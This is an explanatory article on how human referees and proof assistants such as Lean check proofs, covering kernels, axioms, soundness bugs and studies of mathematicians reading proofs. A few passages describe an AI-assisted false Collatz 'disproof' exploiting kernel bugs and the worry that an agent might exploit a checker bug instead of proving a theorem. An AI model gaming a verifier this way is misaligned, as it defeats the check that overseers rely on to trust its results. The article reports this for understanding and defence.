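# Human and automated proof checking: what each catches and what each misses

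## What it means to check a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument meant to show that a statement must be true, and checking it means deciding whether the argument succeeds. For most of the history of mathematics, people did this by reading. Over roughly the last half century, computer scientists have also built programs that check proofs mechanically, and mathematicians have used them on well-known results such as the four colour theorem and the prime number theorem. AI systems now write research proofs too, and some of these come with a certificate from a checking program. OKDIARIO's *Los matemáticos avisan* reports that up to ten AI results made public in August 2026 had such certificates.

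Proof checking can fail in several ways, and distinguishing them takes a few definitions. People often say that human readers overlook slips but sense when an argument is unsound, while programs catch every slip but can't detect what the argument is for. This is partly right, but it treats several different failures as one.

### Informal and formal proofs

An informal proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, for human readers, with the routine steps left out. For example, a textbook would prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even: if m = 2a and n = 2b, then m + n = 2(a + b). The reader supplies the rest, including the meaning of "even" and the distributive law, which lets the 2 move outside the bracket. Research proofs leave out far more. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe them as "saturated with tacit assumptions and gaps"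 and dependent on what the mathematical community already understands.

A formal proof includes every step and is written in a language with fully specified rules, so a program can check each inference. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either belongs to a set of axioms fixed in advance or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The list proves its last entry. One can check the list by comparing strings of symbols, without considering what the statements are about.

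Writing such lists by hand was never practical for anything complicated. Proof assistants changed that. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write formal proofs and which then checks them. In Lean, the theorem about even numbers looks like this:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Nat, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m + n = 2 * c := by
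  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the formal statement of the theorem: if m = 2a for some a, and n = 2b for some b, then m + n = 2c for some c. The last three lines are the proof. They name the numbers a and b, take c to be a + b, and justify the equation by substituting and then applying `Nat.mul_add`, Lean's name for the distributive law. Lean rejects the proof if that name is deleted, although no human reader would need it. Translating informal mathematics into this form is called formalisation.

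### Where the claim comes from

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the topologist Thurston (1994) wrote that people are "usually not very good in checking *formal correctness* of proofs" but "quite good at detecting potential weaknesses or flaws in proofs".

Thurston was responding to the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned a year earlier that their colleagues were blurring the line between proved theorems and informed speculation, and had used some of his work as an example. He replied that he did have a proof, in the sense of a complete flow of ideas that had survived a great deal of scrutiny, but that hardly anyone else yet thought in the terms it used. He had to teach people those terms before they could check anything, and at one stage he was sending lecture notes to about 1,200 of them. His sentence about detecting flaws is therefore part of a defence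 of a social process, in which mathematics is reliable primarily because people think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because anyone verifies documents line by line. He added that he was not asking for weaker standards of proof or criticising those who work on formal proofs.

Thurston's own example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then a few months old. He wrote that experts had quickly come to believe it was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Reviewers then found a gap in a crucial part of the argument, so subtle that Wiles had missed it completely, and he and Richard Taylor needed another year to close it. The experts had overlooked an invalid step but were right that the proof was basically correct, though one success is little evidence of how often such confidence is justified.

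Thurston says little about machines in this passage. He remarks that computers, unlike humans, are good at formal processes, and he calls formalising mathematics a very big but very worthwhile project. He does not claim that programs miss what people catch.

In *Passages of Proof*, a 2002 survey of the idea of proof, Calude, Calude and Marcus describe "artificial" mathematicians as "far less ingenious and subtle" than human ones but "infinitely more patient and diligent". They are discussing theorem provers, programs that help to find proofs. Ingenuity matters a good deal for finding a proof. It is much less clear whether it matters for checking a formal proof, where the rules settle every step, and their comparison does not cover that case.

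In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, a paper that classifies the people and programs that verify proofs, Yampolskiy (2016) presents the two quotations together as evidence of a trade-off between human and automated verifiers. He concludes that automated verifiers are excellent at spotting incorrect deductions but much worse than humans at seeing the "big picture" in a proof. He gives no case or experiment to support this, so the full claim rests on a topologist's defence of his own practice and a remark about a different kind of program.

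A claim with weak sources may still be true, but quotations from those sources are limited evidence for it. In *As Thurston Says?*, Hanna and Larvor make this point about Thurston. Writers on philosophy and education have cited his essay hundreds of times, often as if it reported the settled view of the profession. Thurston warned readers not to assume a uniform practice of proof, and he noted that he knew geometric fields best and that written documents might count for more in algebraic ones. Hanna and Larvor go further and argue that his reasoning, strictly taken, covers only pioneering work that the community cannot yet assess. They also cite experiments in which mathematicians disagreed about whether a short elementary proof was valid.

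Other mathematicians of equal standing hold nearly the opposite view. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, turned to a proof assistant so that he would not have to worry about mistakes in his work. John Harrison, who works on formal verification, called the traditional social process an anachronism that formalisation would sweep away. Hales (2013) holds that carefully written proof checkers make fewer errors than mathematicians do. None of this refutes Thurston, since a checker could make fewer errors overall and still miss a kind that people catch. Finding out whether it does requires knowing what kinds of error there are.

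### Local errors and global objections

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew a useful distinction between "local" and "global" errors in a page of advice on his blog, *On "local" and "global" errors in mathematical papers, and how to detect them*. The page was online by February 2018, when Nagoya University's *Links to Tao's blog articles* included it.

A local error is an invalid step, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, or a small cluster of steps that do not fit together. Tao also counts two kinds of error that no single step contains. One is circularity, where the proof of Lemma 5 relies on Lemma 8 and the proof of Lemma 8 relies on Lemma 5, though each proof may be flawless if the other lemma is granted. The other is a change in a term's meaning, as when a paper proves something about sets that are "small" in one sense and applies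 it to sets that are "small" in another. A reader who checks each line separately can miss both.

A global objection is a reason to think that a proof must fail somewhere, even if the reader doesn't know where. Tao calls the fault a global error, but "objection" is safer here because the reader has a reason to disbelieve the proof without having located a mistake. The plainest example is a counterexample to the conclusion. Another is showing that the argument, if it worked, would also prove something false.

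A referee can know that a proof contains an error without having found it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Suppose a referee notices that a long, newly submitted proof of the theorem never uses the condition that n is greater than 2. The same argument would then show that a² + b² = c² has no solutions in positive whole numbers. But 3² + 4² = 5², so at least one step in the proof must be wrong.

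The counterexample can also help find the faulty line. Here is a short, invented example of such a manuscript. It assumes that a, b and c have no common divisor and tries to derive a contradiction. The right-hand columns test each line with n = 2.

| Line of the manuscript | a = 3, b = 4, c = 5 | a = 4, b = 3, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ | 9 + 16 = 25: true | 16 + 9 = 25: true |
| 2. aⁿ = (c − b)(cⁿ⁻¹ + cⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹) | 9 = 1 × 9: true | 16 = 2 × 8: true |
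| 3. The two factors share no divisor, so each is an nth power | 1 = 1² and 9 = 3²: true | 2 and 8 are both even, and neither is a square: false |
| 4. The second factor is never an nth power, a contradiction | 9 = 3²: false | 8 is not a square: true |

In each column, a false line eventually follows a true one, and the step between them is invalid for n = 2. This happens at different lines in the two columns, so this manuscript contains at least two local errors, although the global objection implied only that there was at least one.

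The objection fails if the author can defend every doubtful line by an argument that does need n to be greater than 2, or if a theorem cited along the way implicitly requires that condition. Some global objections are even weaker, such as the feeling that the methods are too elementary for so hard a problem, which can only raise suspicion. Still, experts do use such judgements successfully. A contributor to Mizar's *False theorems in print?* recalls that he and Joe Harris realised immediately that a published theorem on cubic fourfolds must be wrong, and that a student of Harris's later found the error. Tao calls this ability a mathematical sense of smell, and in remarks reported in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, he said that generative AI lacked it. He was talking about systems that write informal proofs, so his remark does not apply to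 proof assistants, which work quite differently.

Tao's distinction concerns how a reader detects an error. Calude and colleagues draw a different one, between benign mistakes, which an author can always correct, and malign ones, which destroy the result. A local error can be either. The gap in Wiles's proof was local and turned out to be benign. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a local error in it eleven years later. The error invalidated Kempe's proof, and the theorem was not proved until 1976.

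### What a program can miss

If a global objection to a proof is right, the proof must also contain a local error, because true starting assumptions and valid steps would make the conclusion true. A program that checks every step will therefore reject the proof if the program is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid step. Soundness depends mainly on the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that makes the final decision. Such a program doesn't test whether the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would also apply to n = 2, but it still rejects the proof because at least one line does not follow.

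Formal checking also catches circular reasoning and changes in a term's meaning, two kinds of local error whose parts may be scattered across a proof. In Hilbert's definition, each entry may rely only on earlier entries, which rules out circularity. Inferring Aᵢ from Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ requires the two copies of Aⱼ to match exactly, so a term cannot change its meaning between them. A proof assistant enforces both rules at every step, including steps hundreds of pages apart, where a human reader's memory is least reliable.

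Yampolskiy's sentence therefore needs correcting. A sound program can reject a proof whose overall strategy fails without assessing that strategy, but it cannot diagnose the failure. A rejection at line 4 looks much the same whether the author left out a routine argument or chose a hopeless strategy, whereas a global objection indicates which problem is more likely. A global objection also takes less work. The referee in the example needed only one observation, but someone must translate the entire manuscript into the program's language before the program can check it.

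If a sound program rejects every flawed step, any error it misses must lie outside the steps. That leaves three separate questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked.

A proof assistant is better than any person at checking whether the steps of a formal proof follow. This is also the most important check for fluent AI-written mathematics. Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that making AI systems write in a formally verified language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but incorrect proofs.

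*Fidelity* is whether the formal version of a theorem means what its author intended. If it doesn't, a program can accept a worthless theorem without making any mistake. In the earlier example, a number m is even if there is an a with m = 2a. If someone swaps two letters and writes a = 2m, every number counts as even, because every number can be doubled. Lean will still accept a proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", but the theorem no longer has anything to do with even numbers. Most readers would spot the swap in a three-line statement. Such an error is harder to spot in a research theorem, because the formal statement includes every definition it uses, and those definitions rest on others. Thurston wrote that formal correctness is manageable on a small scale, but that on a large scale, small choices about definitions turn into huge numbers of interdependent choices.

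*Does anyone understand why the result holds?* A proof can pass the other two tests and fail this one. According to OKDIARIO, Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026 that mathematics was very close to having an important result that was proved and verified but that no human could understand or explain. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, asked its readers whether they would find a Lean-verified proof of P ≠ NP, the field's central conjecture, satisfying if they could not follow it. Thurston saw the same concern in the controversy over the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a massive computation. He thought that the critics mostly accepted the result and wanted more than the knowledge that it was true.

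Proofs written by people can also be hard to understand. Mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups by hand, in some 10,000 to 15,000 pages by about 100 authors, and Calude and colleagues cite it as a purely deductive proof that is hard or impossible to grasp as a whole. People can also doubt a theorem even when they have a proof of it. Calude and colleagues repeat a story that the number theorist Edmund Landau kept a complete proof in his desk drawer for years because he could not believe the theorem until it made intuitive sense to him.

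Philosophers disagree about how much the third question matters. On what *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Proof* (2026) calls the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if someone could in principle turn it into a formal one. The paper holds that correctness in this sense does not settle what a proof is worth as a source of knowledge, and it disputes the short step from the Standard View to treating machines that guarantee correctness as ideal mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede go further and include understanding in the definition of a proof, so an argument that nobody can share and follow is not a proof. On their definition, a proof assistant can certify every step of an argument without establishing that it is a proof.

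## How a proof assistant checks a proof

The square of an even number is even. On paper the proof takes one line: if m = 2a, then m · m = 2(a · m), which is twice a whole number. In Lean, a person might write it like this:

```lean
theorem even_sq (m : Nat) (h : ∃ a : Nat, m = 2 * a) :
    ∃ c : Nat, m * m = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h
  exact ⟨a * m, by rw [ha, Nat.mul_assoc]⟩
```

The first two lines, up to `:=`, are the formal statement. The rest contains tactics, which are commands for building a proof. `obtain` splits the hypothesis h into a number, named a, and the fact that m = 2a, named ha. `exact` supplies a · m as the number c, which leaves the equation m · m = 2(a · m) to prove. `rw` replaces m by 2a throughout and regroups the product using `Nat.mul_assoc`, the associative law, after which the two sides are identical.

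### The proof term

Tactics are programs, and they never reach the kernel. The kernel receives only what they produce, a proof term, which is one expression that records the entire argument. Anyone can print it. The term that `rw` generates is cluttered, but a person could write this tidier one for the same theorem:

```lean
fun m h =>
  Exists.elim h (fun a ha =>
    Exists.intro (a * m)
      (Eq.trans (congrArg (fun x : Nat => x * m) ha)
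                (Nat.mul_assoc 2 a m)))
```

The kernel uses types to check a proof term. In ordinary programming, types classify data. For example, 7 is a whole number and "seven" is text, so a compiler will reject code that divides one by the other. In Lean's logic, a mathematical statement such as m = 2a is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term, starting with its innermost parts, then compares the result with the formal statement.

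| Part of the term | Type the kernel computes |
|---|---|
| `ha` | m = 2a |
| `congrArg (fun x : Nat => x * m) ha` | m · m = (2a) · m |
| `Nat.mul_assoc 2 a m` | (2a) · m = 2(a · m) |
| `Eq.trans` applied to the two equations above | m · m = 2(a · m) |
| `Exists.intro (a * m)` with that equation | there is a c with m · m = 2c |
| The whole term | for every m, if m is twice some number, so is m · m |

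`Eq.trans` joins two equations, and its type requires the right side of the first to match the left side of the second. Here both are (2a) · m, so the step passes. The matching is slightly looser than in Hilbert's definition, because the kernel also calculates and accepts 2 + 2 as a match for 4. This makes proofs shorter and the kernel more complicated.

### When a step is wrong

Suppose the author forgets a factor of 2 and offers a · a instead of a · m. Lean stops with this message:

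```
error: unsolved goals
m a : Nat
ha : m = 2 * a
⊢ 2 * (a * (2 * a)) = 2 * (a * a)
```

The last line is what remains to be proved. It is false for every a except 0; with a = 1, for example, it becomes 4 = 2. The message shows exactly where the proof stopped, but not that this equation is false, that the mistake was choosing a · a, or that the theorem is true and a different choice would prove it.

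If we delete `Nat.mul_assoc` from the correct proof, Lean again reports "unsolved goals". This time the remaining equation is (2a) · (2a) = 2(a · (2a)), which is true for every a. Lean gives the same kind of error for this missing routine step as for the wrong idea in the earlier proof, so someone has to look at the equation to work out which problem the proof has.

Both errors arise while Lean is running the tactics, before the kernel has anything to check. Kernel messages tend to be terser. In the forum post *Inductive datatype definition failure*, bblaxill (2023) described porting a definition from Agda, another proof assistant, and getting a kernel error because certain parameters "cannot contain local variables". The message included the rule but didn't help bblaxill work out whether a definition that looked reasonable should have passed.

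A step can also fail because it cites a true theorem that doesn't justify it. Alama and Kahle's *Checking proofs* reproduces a textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". Someone formalising that line could easily cite `even_sq`, which proves the converse. A tired referee might let this through, since both statements are true and sound alike. The kernel would reject it, because `even_sq` takes a proof that a number is even and returns a proof that its square is even, and this step needs the reverse.

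### Patience, and the lack of a plan

The kernel does the same kind of comparison however long the proof is. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks the same day. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that one checker accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) in the exported proof in three and a quarter minutes on 64 threads.

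No referee could read that much, let alone give the last lemma the same attention as the first. More generally, Alama and Kahle wrote that computers manipulate symbols "with less regard for tedium" than people do. Programs do have limits on how long they will work, but these are usually settings. Another checker in Sutherland's log processed 175,187 files and stopped early on five of them because it reached its default step limit. All five passed once he raised the limit. Anyone who reads such a log needs to know whether the checker found an error or ran out of steps.

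The kernel checks declarations one at a time, with no representation of the proof's overall plan. Once it has accepted a lemma, later proofs can cite the lemma by its statement, but nothing in the check represents why the author wanted it. Renaming `even_sq` or surrounding it with fifty true but useless lemmas would not change the result. The only idea in the proof is to choose a · m, and in the proof term that choice is just one of the inputs to `Exists.intro`. Likewise, the kernel expands and compares definitions with no record of the concepts they were meant to capture.

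This describes the kernel. A proof assistant comes with other programs, and some of them do examine a theorem as a whole.

Counterexample finders are the clearest example. Isabelle has two, Nitpick and Quickcheck, and Lean users have a library called Plausible. They search small or random values for a case in which a statement fails. On the leftover equation from the a · a mistake, such a tool only has to try a = 1 to find the counterexample that the error message left out. These tools can also help find errors in the statement of a theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians to claims of this kind, includes a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows a, b and c to be 0. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A reader who knows the theorem may well see what the author meant to write and miss the error, but a search through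 small values tries zero almost immediately.

A linter is a program that flags legal but suspicious code. Lean's linter warns when a proof never uses one of its named hypotheses. The referee in the earlier example made the same observation about the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a program can raise at least one standard global objection automatically. The warning is more informative once the kernel has accepted the proof, because the theorem must then hold without the unused hypothesis. If that hypothesis were "n is greater than 2", the theorem without it would contradict 3² + 4² = 5², so either the formal statement or the checker would have to contain an error.

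Programs can therefore assess a proof as a whole, but these tools do so only to a small extent. A counterexample finder needs a statement that it can test on particular values, and failing to find a counterexample proves nothing. People have computed huge numbers of zeros of the Riemann zeta function without settling the Riemann hypothesis. An author can avoid the linter's warning about an unused hypothesis by using it in a step that doesn't need it. Each tool automates a single objection that a person thought of in advance, so the tools are much closer to a checklist than to the sense of smell that Tao describes. Neither tool affects whether the kernel accepts a proof.

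### What has to be trusted

The de Bruijn criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who led Automath, one of the earliest proof-checking projects. Under this criterion, a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, separate program can check. The tactics, and any AI system that writes them, can then be arbitrarily large and unreliable, because the small program rejects any bad proof term they produce.

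In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack separated two questions. The first is whether the object really is a proof of the formal statement in the given logic. Readers can settle this with any checker they trust, though doing so involves trusting more than the kernel. The second question, fidelity, is whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean, and answering it requires human judgement.

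Lean accepts axioms without proof. It provides three, according to the *Axioms* chapter of its reference manual. One makes logically equivalent statements equal, another lets a mathematician treat related objects as one object, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. Users can add more, including false ones.

The placeholder `sorry` works through an extra axiom of this kind. It can stand in for any proof, so people can leave a lemma unfinished and carry on. Lean gives a warning where `sorry` appears, but a later theorem in a different file can depend on that lemma. `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, even indirectly, and an unfinished lemma shows up there as `sorryAx`. For the five main theorems in Alpöge's library, Sutherland found only the three standard axioms. Some tools automatically enforce a restriction on axioms. The documentation for *verify proof*,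 a checking service from the AI company Axiom, lists separate errors for a proof that uses `sorry`, an axiom outside the allowed set and a theorem whose statement has changed.

Such checks can reject a theorem only if someone passes it to them. In *Checks for correctness*, Rute (2025) examined a project that had used Lean to settle a very large number of questions in algebra. He asked whether all 10,657 implications it had explicitly proved true, and all 586,925 it had explicitly proved false, had actually reached the external checker, though he had no particular reason to suspect a problem.

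Lean's main kernel is a C++ program, so its verdict also depends on the compiler that translated it and the processor that ran it. Some Lean tactics accept the output of compiled code as part of a proof, which adds Lean's own compiler to the trusted base. Repeating the check on other machines helps guard against random faults. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported file, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib.

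Dishonest code is harder to deal with. Tactics are programs, so building someone else's proof means running their code. Lean's reference manual warns that a determined attacker could use this to compromise the user's system, after which no check run on that machine can be trusted. A subtler attack would change how Lean interprets the theorem, so that the code proves a different statement from the one on the screen.

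The manual's "gold standard" against this is a tool called Comparator. Someone the reader trusts writes a short challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of its proof and imports only trusted libraries. Comparator checks that the untrusted solution proves the same statement, with the same underlying definitions and no unapproved axioms, and then has a kernel check the proof. For the Riemann proof, the challenge consisted of five statements that depended only on Mathlib, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that Comparator and a second, independently written comparison tool both found a match. The kernels ran on an exported file of plain data, where no hostile code from the original source could run.

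Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the right theorem, but it lets readers review that file and the definitions behind it instead of the 17 million lines.

### Soundness bugs

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug lets a user prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in its kernel in July 2026.

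Patrick Hulin found the first flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and Comparator was unaffected.

The second was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of what went wrong.

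The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the rules for building its members. The type is nested if its definition uses the new type as a parameter of another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily converts such a definition into a group of simpler types that refer to one another. If a type had a parameter that none of its rules mentioned, the parameter disappeared during the conversion, and the kernel never checked the expression the author had supplied for it. Kumar's proof had an invalid expression in that position. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it, but the code sent the definition straight to the kernel.

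On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, had also accepted the disproof, but because of an unrelated bug that its maintainers had fixed days earlier. The expression hidden from the official kernel's checks was built to get past the old nanoda as well. Kumar thought it a coincidence that the two bugs came to light so close together, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. According to Lean's release notes, the official kernel's bug could be exploited even through Comparator, and anyone who might face malicious proofs should update nanoda too.

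More faults turned up that summer. In August the developers tightened the kernel's rules for inductive types again, according to Lean's notes for version 4.34. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it got Lean's editor to put check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That flaw was in a function for cutting up text, outside the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This is one reason the later checks on the exported file are stronger evidence than the library's successful compilation.

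None of these accounts reports a published theorem that turned out false because of a soundness bug. The bogus Collatz result lasted three days. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, has long argued that this is normal. In an exchange with Schmalz and others on the Isabelle mailing list, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, his post about the Collatz episode on the blog Machine Logic, notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

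Paulson's experience is good evidence that honest users rarely hit soundness bugs, which tend to lie in obscure parts of the system that ordinary mathematics doesn't use. It is weaker evidence about an AI system under pressure to produce something the checker accepts. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the suggested fix for the Collatz bug, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and some people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He considers this concern theoretical so far, because he has seen no agent try it without being told to.

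### Who checks the checker?

A program that checks proofs can itself have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises this worry about the Riemann proof and gives the usual answer that people have written Lean kernels in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A presentation by Lean (2026) names four of these kernels and adds that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone. Breitner counted 36 checkers by December in the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs them all on the same tests. One of those tests, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules*, contains a proof of a contradiction that the checker nanoda used to accept.

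The false Collatz proof needed two different bugs to get past two kernels, so the second kernel made cheating harder. But bugs in two kernels are unlikely to let the same false proof through unless someone deliberately combines them. The kernels are also not fully independent. A third one, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

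Breitner wanted a checker with a proof of its own correctness. His first attempt, in late July, justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran, so that every accepted proof would have its own guarantee. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. He then built con-leche, whose guarantee covers the program as a whole. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche and a related checker called con-ron each have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. These formal proofs also guard against a flaw in Lean's logic itself, which adding more ordinary kernels would not do because they all implement the same rules.

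Con-leche was so new that the copy bundled with Lean 4.36 did not support one of the types in the Riemann proof and produced no verdict. Sutherland had to build a newer version, which accepted the proof. He ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool, and Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. Someone might reasonably object to the use of Claude for both. Sutherland published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, so others do not have to trust him. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest independent check in under four minutes.

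The proof that con-leche is correct needs a checker too. Sutherland built the program with Lean's own tools, so he was still trusting the compiler. The qualifier "relative to set theory" is needed because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so some assumption has to come from outside the system.

The formal Riemann theorem could be false only if the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche were all wrong about the same file. Con-leche could be wrong only if there were a fault in its correctness proof, in the compiler or hardware, or in set theory itself. A fault in set theory would be a problem for nearly all of mathematics, including the proofs that people check by reading.

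## How mathematicians read and referee proofs

A mathematician who reads a proof produces a verdict and perhaps a page of comments, whereas a proof assistant can print a log of everything it checked. To learn how mathematicians check proofs, researchers therefore have to watch them or ask them. Education researchers have watched them read short proofs and, more recently, whole papers. Philosophers and sociologists have asked editors and referees what happens to papers submitted to journals.

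### Judging short proofs

In a 2003 study, Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates four arguments for the theorem that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Without help, the students did no better than chance at telling which arguments were valid. Selden and Selden contrasted this with "remarkably uniform agreement" among research mathematicians, but they had not tested any. Keith Weber tested eight mathematicians in 2008, and they were unanimous on only two of the four arguments. One person dissented on another argument, and two on the remaining one.

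Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, repeated the test with 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University, and added two arguments. The participants read alone, on a screen, for as long as they liked, while infrared cameras recorded where they looked.

| Argument | What a reader might object to | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
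|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If 3 divides n², then 3 divides n | Treats a multiple of 3 plus 1 as divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2. The same theorem | Correct idea, untidily written | 7 | 11 |
| 3. The same theorem | Goes straight from "3 divides n · n" to "3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| 4. The same theorem | Assumes at the start that n is a multiple of 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c | Takes a limit using unstated "properties of e" | 6 | 11 |
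| 6. Infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1 | One line is false | 0 | 8 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The 12 mathematicians rejected them in all 36 verdicts, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54. Argument 4 makes the same kind of mistake as citing `even_sq` when the proof needs its converse.

The false line in argument 6, that any number with remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder, is harder to spot. The argument assumes that there are only finitely many primes with remainder 1, multiplies them and adds 4. If 5 were the only such prime, the result would be 5 + 4 = 9. But the only prime factor of 9 is 3, which has remainder 3. Because the theorem is true, readers could not find the error by looking for a counterexample to the conclusion and had to doubt either that line or the method.

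These results show that professional mathematicians can check steps very reliably when a proof is short and they are asked to judge it, which counts against the idea that people are simply bad at such checking.

The eye movements support the same conclusion. Both groups took about as long to read the proofs, but the mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 79 times per proof and the students' about 53 times. Most of the extra movement was between neighbouring lines. In argument 6, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked from one line back to the previous line and then returned, which suggests that they were looking for the reason one followed from the other. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on steps that needed such a reason than on steps that did not, and the students 5.0 more times. Six steps needed a reason and only two did not, so both groups would show some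 excess in any case, and the informative result is the difference between the groups. Students also spent more of their time on formulae, 55% against 45%, although most of the logic is in the words around the formulae.

In this experiment, the mathematicians differed from the students mainly in how closely they examined individual steps. Inglis and Alcock found no sign that the mathematicians looked around the proof more widely.

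The mathematicians' verdicts on arguments 2, 3 and 5 split evenly, with 18 for valid and 18 for invalid. Argument 3 shows how readers can disagree without misreading a line. It leaves unstated the fact that a prime such as 3 must divide one of the factors of any product it divides. Readers who supply that fact themselves have a complete proof, but those who think the author should have stated it see an argument that assumes nearly everything it was meant to prove. In Lean the question wouldn't arise, because the proof term would have to include the fact.

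Argument 5 drew more sophisticated objections. One mathematician pointed out that textbooks usually define the logarithm as this integral and use it to define the exponential function, so an argument that goes the other way must state its definitions clearly. Another worried about how much calculus was hidden behind the phrase "by the properties of e". Both thought the argument would probably work. Mathematicians who judged a proof "invalid" therefore sometimes meant that it left out too much, rather than that a step was false.

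Inglis and Alcock considered two explanations for the split. Some readers may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation should bring them to agree, or mathematicians may have different standards for how much an author can leave out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues followed this up in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), asking 109 research-active mathematicians about one argument from undergraduate calculus. There was again substantial disagreement, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. That favours the second explanation, since there is no obvious reason for applied mathematicians to be more careless. Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it, which fits either explanation, because readers can point to a problem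 they have found but can't be sure they haven't missed one.

A later study suggests that the disagreement is narrower than these results imply. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. This agreement is reassuring about shared standards, but we can infer little from it about how often readers would catch a bad proof. Argument 5 is still a reason for caution when asking people to mark proofs, including those written by AI systems, as simply right or wrong.

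### Do mathematicians skim first?

Several mathematicians in Weber's study said that they look over a whole proof before examining the details, as one might expect if experts judge a proof by its overall shape. In a later survey by Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 92% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Large majorities also said that they skimmed when refereeing.

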